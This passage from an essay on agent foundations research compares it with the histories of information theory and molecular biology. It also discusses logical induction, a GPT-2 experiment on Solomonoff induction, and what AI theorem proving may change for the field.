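One participant in another forum discussion found it hard to imagine Darwin, Carnot or Shannon saying that their work depended on quick feedback from existing systems. This is fair to Shannon, who proved his theorems on paper and didn't need experiments to confirm them. But he already had a problem worth solving from the telephone network, along with kinds of noise that engineers could measure.

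Engineers could also test Shannon's results by counting errors, and these tests showed where the theory helped and where it didn't. Someone who applies a definition of agency to a bacterium or a company has no errors to count, because people don't agree on the right answer.

| Theory | What its inventor could already observe | The question |
|---|---|---|
| Carnot's theory of heat engines, 1824 | Steam engines | How much work can any engine get from a given amount of heat? |
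| Turing's theory of computation, 1936 | People calculating by hand | Can a mechanical procedure settle every question in logic? |
| Shannon's theory of communication, 1948 | Telephones, telegraphs and ciphers | How fast can anyone send messages reliably over a noisy line? |
| A theory of agency | People, animals and AI systems | Several candidates, none agreed |

Turing had no working computer, so a theory of this kind can come before the technology. But all three successful theories answered a question that someone could state without using the theory's own terms. This suggests that agent foundations needs such a question more than it needs experiments.

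### The search for the basis of life

Biology is a less encouraging precedent for working from first principles. A researcher from a project at MIRI recalled David Bau, a computer scientist who studies the inner workings of neural networks, describing it at a workshop. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to explain life from first principles. John von Neumann designed a machine on an imaginary grid of cells that could copy itself. He also reasoned that living things must pass on hereditary information in digital form so that they can correct errors, but he got no further. Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray images, and nearly all later advances in biochemistry came from experiments.

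A defender of theory replied that this story leaves out Erwin Schrödinger. In *What Is Life?* (1944) he argued that the hereditary molecule must be an "aperiodic crystal". It has to be stable, like a crystal, but its pattern can't simply repeat, because a repeating pattern records almost nothing. An endless ABABAB, for example, has an entropy of zero. Crick and Watson both credited the book with guiding them.

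Schrödinger used the word "crystal" loosely, for a large molecule whose atoms keep a fixed order, which answers another objection, that DNA in a living cell isn't a crystal. It matters more that proteins also fit his description, and many biologists of the time thought genes were made of protein. Theory had narrowed the search, but experiments were needed to show which molecule genes are made of. Schrödinger also relied on measurements of how often X-rays cause mutations, not on first principles alone.

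The next problem was how DNA specifies proteins, and here a beautiful theory failed. DNA has four letters, while proteins have twenty kinds of building block, so the cell needs "words" of at least three letters. In 1957 Crick, John Griffith and Leslie Orgel proposed a code that a cell could not misread by starting in the wrong place. Such a code can't include AAA, because a run of As looks the same from any starting point, and the same goes for the other three letters. Of any three words that are rotations of one another, such as ACG, CGA and GAC, it can include only one. This leaves at most

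(64 − 4) / 3 = 20 words,

which is exactly the number required.

This code was well designed, but cells don't use it. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei added RNA, the cell's working copy of DNA, to an extract from bacteria. Their RNA was one letter repeated over and over, and the extract made a chain of one repeated building block. The theory had ruled out the word made of that letter alone, but the experiment showed that it stands for a building block. Cells turned out to use 61 of the 64 words for building blocks.

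The defender of theory also cited neuroscience as an example of data without theory. Neuroscientists have collected ever finer measurements for a century, and many think the field still barely understands the brain. For instance, they can learn almost nothing from the huge literature on the cortex's structure about whether different regions run the same algorithm, because nobody knows how the structure relates to what the cortex does.

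Biologists needed Schrödinger to suggest what to look for, and Nirenberg and Matthaei to show which elegant idea was wrong. Researchers in agent foundations already have elegant ideas, but they have had much more trouble finding an experiment that could rule one out.

### Would a finished theory need testing?

A forum post of June 2026 argued that asking for "empirical grounding" in agent foundations makes no sense. If there is a self-contained theory of agency, like the theory of computation, experiments can't improve it, just as building computers doesn't improve the theory of what they can compute. If there is no such theory, researchers should give up the idea and study whatever is left.

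This may be true of a finished theory, but researchers still have to find out which of the two situations they are in. The post gives the example of somebody in the early 1800s who wants a single explanation of why both the sky and lapis lazuli are blue. The sky is blue because air scatters blue light more than red, while lapis is blue because a form of sulphur in it absorbs other colours. Nobody could have discovered this by thinking about the concept of blue. If "agent", like "blue", covers things with different explanations, researchers will probably find that out by examining bacteria, markets and AI systems.

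*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), a post that its author was still rewriting, suggests a way to settle by argument whether the field's goal is possible. It starts from the complaint that the field's progress hasn't made that goal feel any closer. But nobody has shown that the goal is impossible, and people who lose faith in it just stop working on it. Immanuel Kant argued that there are only three possible concepts of God, and that none contains enough to prove God's existence. Somebody might similarly list every level at which one could define agency, and show that none supports the theorems researchers want.

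The post shows what such levels look like for computation:

1. What any machine could compute, given unlimited time and memory.
2. How the number of steps grows with the size of the problem.
3. Which problems are practical to solve in a universe like ours.
4. What real chips and brains compute.

Only the third and fourth levels depend on facts about our universe. Information theory divides in a similar way. The formula for capacity is pure mathematics and would hold in any universe, but somebody has to measure the noise on a particular telephone line. Altair would be right that a theory of agency needs no experiments if the theory belonged entirely to the first level, but developers want to know what particular AI systems will do, which is a fourth-level question.

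### Logical induction and the record since 2014

Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, is the best candidate for a success since Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda. It treats probabilities as prices in an imaginary market with a contract for every mathematical statement. Each contract pays one dollar if its statement is proved true, and its price is the market's probability for that statement.

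Suppose traders can buy and sell a long series of contracts, each of which pays $1 if a particular distant digit of pi is a 7, and nobody can calculate the digits in time. If the price stays at 20 cents, a trader can sell all of the contracts, pay out on about one in ten, and make an average profit of 10 cents on each. Garrabrant and colleagues required that no trader with an efficient strategy be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The price must therefore eventually be about 10 cents, which corresponds to the sensible probability of 10%.

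Garrabrant and colleagues wrote down a program that runs such a market, and derived many other features of good reasoning from the same requirement. By Carnap's criteria, the definition is exact and fruitful. But the requirement concerns only the long run, so a market can set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet it. Shannon's theorems are also about the long run, yet engineers can calculate how close a code of a given length can come to capacity. Logical induction provides no comparable calculation, and its program is much too slow to use. The theory also describes only what a reasoner believes, not what an agent wants or does.

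In the discussion of *We are confused about agency*, Wyeth includes logical induction among the reasonably good concepts researchers have for self-improving agents. Wyeth adds that self-improving systems built from theory tend to be impractical compared with the cruder methods of machine learning.

MIRI has since turned to other work, announcing in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research because it thought alignment research very unlikely to succeed in time. Demski announced that he was leaving that August. But LessWrong's *Agent foundations* index shows that research has continued elsewhere. In 2026 Kosoy announced three papers on predicting sequences, a new group, AIXI Labs, introduced itself, and another researcher began a series on where to take logical induction next.

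MIRI's decision is evidence about how quickly theory can help, but it doesn't show whether a theory of agency is possible. Twelve years is not long for this kind of work, since Shannon's theory came twenty-four years after Nyquist's paper on telegraph speed. But twelve years after that paper, engineers could already use Nyquist's limit on pulses and Hartley's logarithmic measure of information. Logical induction is the closest equivalent in agent foundations, and engineers have found no comparable use for it.

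### Do language models approximate Solomonoff induction?

Wyeth offered Showell one prediction inspired by theory, that language models would be fairly good at Solomonoff induction without any special training. Solomonoff induction favours the patterns that short programs produce. The models would have to pick up each pattern from the text they were given, which researchers call in-context learning.

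Wyeth tested the idea in a one-week project, *LLM in context learning as approximating Solomonoff* (2025). The ideal predictions cannot be computed, but suitable sequences are easy to generate by running randomly chosen programs for a limited time and recording what they print. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues had trained neural networks on sequences like these in *Learning Universal Predictors*, and Wyeth adapted their generator to produce 10,000 binary strings.

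Wyeth then used several sizes of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to predict each digit from the ones before it, and in effect scored them by code length, as in the experiments on the entropy of English. Wyeth compared them with a network trained for this task, and with simple models that look only at the last few digits, similar to Shannon's early models of English. Wyeth had trained the network for only about a tenth as long as the original researchers trained theirs.

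GPT-2 easily beat the simple models and came close to the specially trained network. But the larger versions were not consistently better than the smaller ones, which is odd if better models approximate Solomonoff induction more closely. The larger versions did slightly better on long sequences, so perhaps they took longer to identify the type of task. Wyeth remained unsure whether the models approximate Solomonoff induction or do something else that happens to work.

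Wyeth mentions a related result of Peter Bloem's, that training a model on similar artificial data first makes it better at predicting text. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues for the connection mathematically and concludes from it that someone teaching a model a task with a few examples should choose the ones on which the model is least confident.

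An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows a limit on how good any such approximation can be. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by always choosing the digit that the predictor rates less likely. A short program can produce this sequence, since it only has to run the predictor and do the opposite. Yet the predictor never does better on it than a coin toss. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) uses a generalized form of this argument to show that Solomonoff's approach doesn't achieve its goal, then questions its value as an ideal for machine learning.

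A language model can therefore approximate Solomonoff induction on some sequences but never on all of them, and only experiments can show how well it does on the kinds people care about. Wyeth's result is modest evidence that a very abstract theory can describe real AI systems. But Solomonoff proposed the theory in the 1960s, long before agent foundations was a field, and it concerns prediction. An equally good prediction about a system's goals would be more impressive.

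### What changes when AI can prove theorems

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (the newsletter Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). If AI can do this, one might hope that it will soon supply a theory of agency.

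AI of this kind would have sped up information theory. Mathematicians took five to ten years to make Shannon's proofs rigorous, and a computer might now do that in days. AI might also have found good codes decades earlier. But Bernhard Riemann had stated his conjecture exactly, so everybody knew what a proof had to establish, while McMillan was working from Shannon's sketch of 1947, which did not make this clear.

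Shannon's hardest step was choosing the problem and the quantities, and a small change in either could have spoiled the theory. If he had required no errors at all, the greatest rate for the channel that flips 11 per cent of its digits would have been zero. A computer could have proved this without revealing that a slightly different question had a far more useful answer. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition of agency, but not that the definition captures what people mean by agency.

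Still, quick proofs should make it easier to choose definitions, because researchers judge a definition partly by its consequences. Suppose the engineers in Wentworth's story had asked an AI whether a signal with zero correlation to a secret can still reveal it. The AI could have produced the example Y = X² at once, and the engineers would have known to look for a better measure. A researcher who can get a proof or a counterexample in an afternoon can try many more definitions. But researchers could also pile up theorems about the wrong definition, since the number of theorems may be no better a guide to progress than the number of nails was to the Soviet factory's output.

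The evidence from researchers is thin, and AI has improved since they gave it. In March 2026 a forum member asked *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. A colleague of David Lorell, who works with Wentworth on natural latents, replied that Lorell tried to hand something to a language model about once a day. The models were most useful for finding known results, and could sometimes complete technically dense but conceptually simple proofs. For anything novel they were "almost always useless", producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. A later reply described two newer models, Fable and Sol, as definite upgrades at what earlier ones already did fairly well, but left open whether they were better at the rest.

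By October 2026 at least one researcher was relying on AI for much more of the mathematics. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* treats a person at different times as a series of players who may work against one another, and defines new kinds of equilibrium for such games. It appeared in LessWrong.ru's *Сборщик RSS-лент*, a feed of the forum's posts. The idea of applying game theory to self-sabotage came from the author's earlier work, and the author then developed the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance". This is a plausible division of labour for the near future, with people choosing what to define and AI working out what follows, though AI may soon be able to choose the definitions too.
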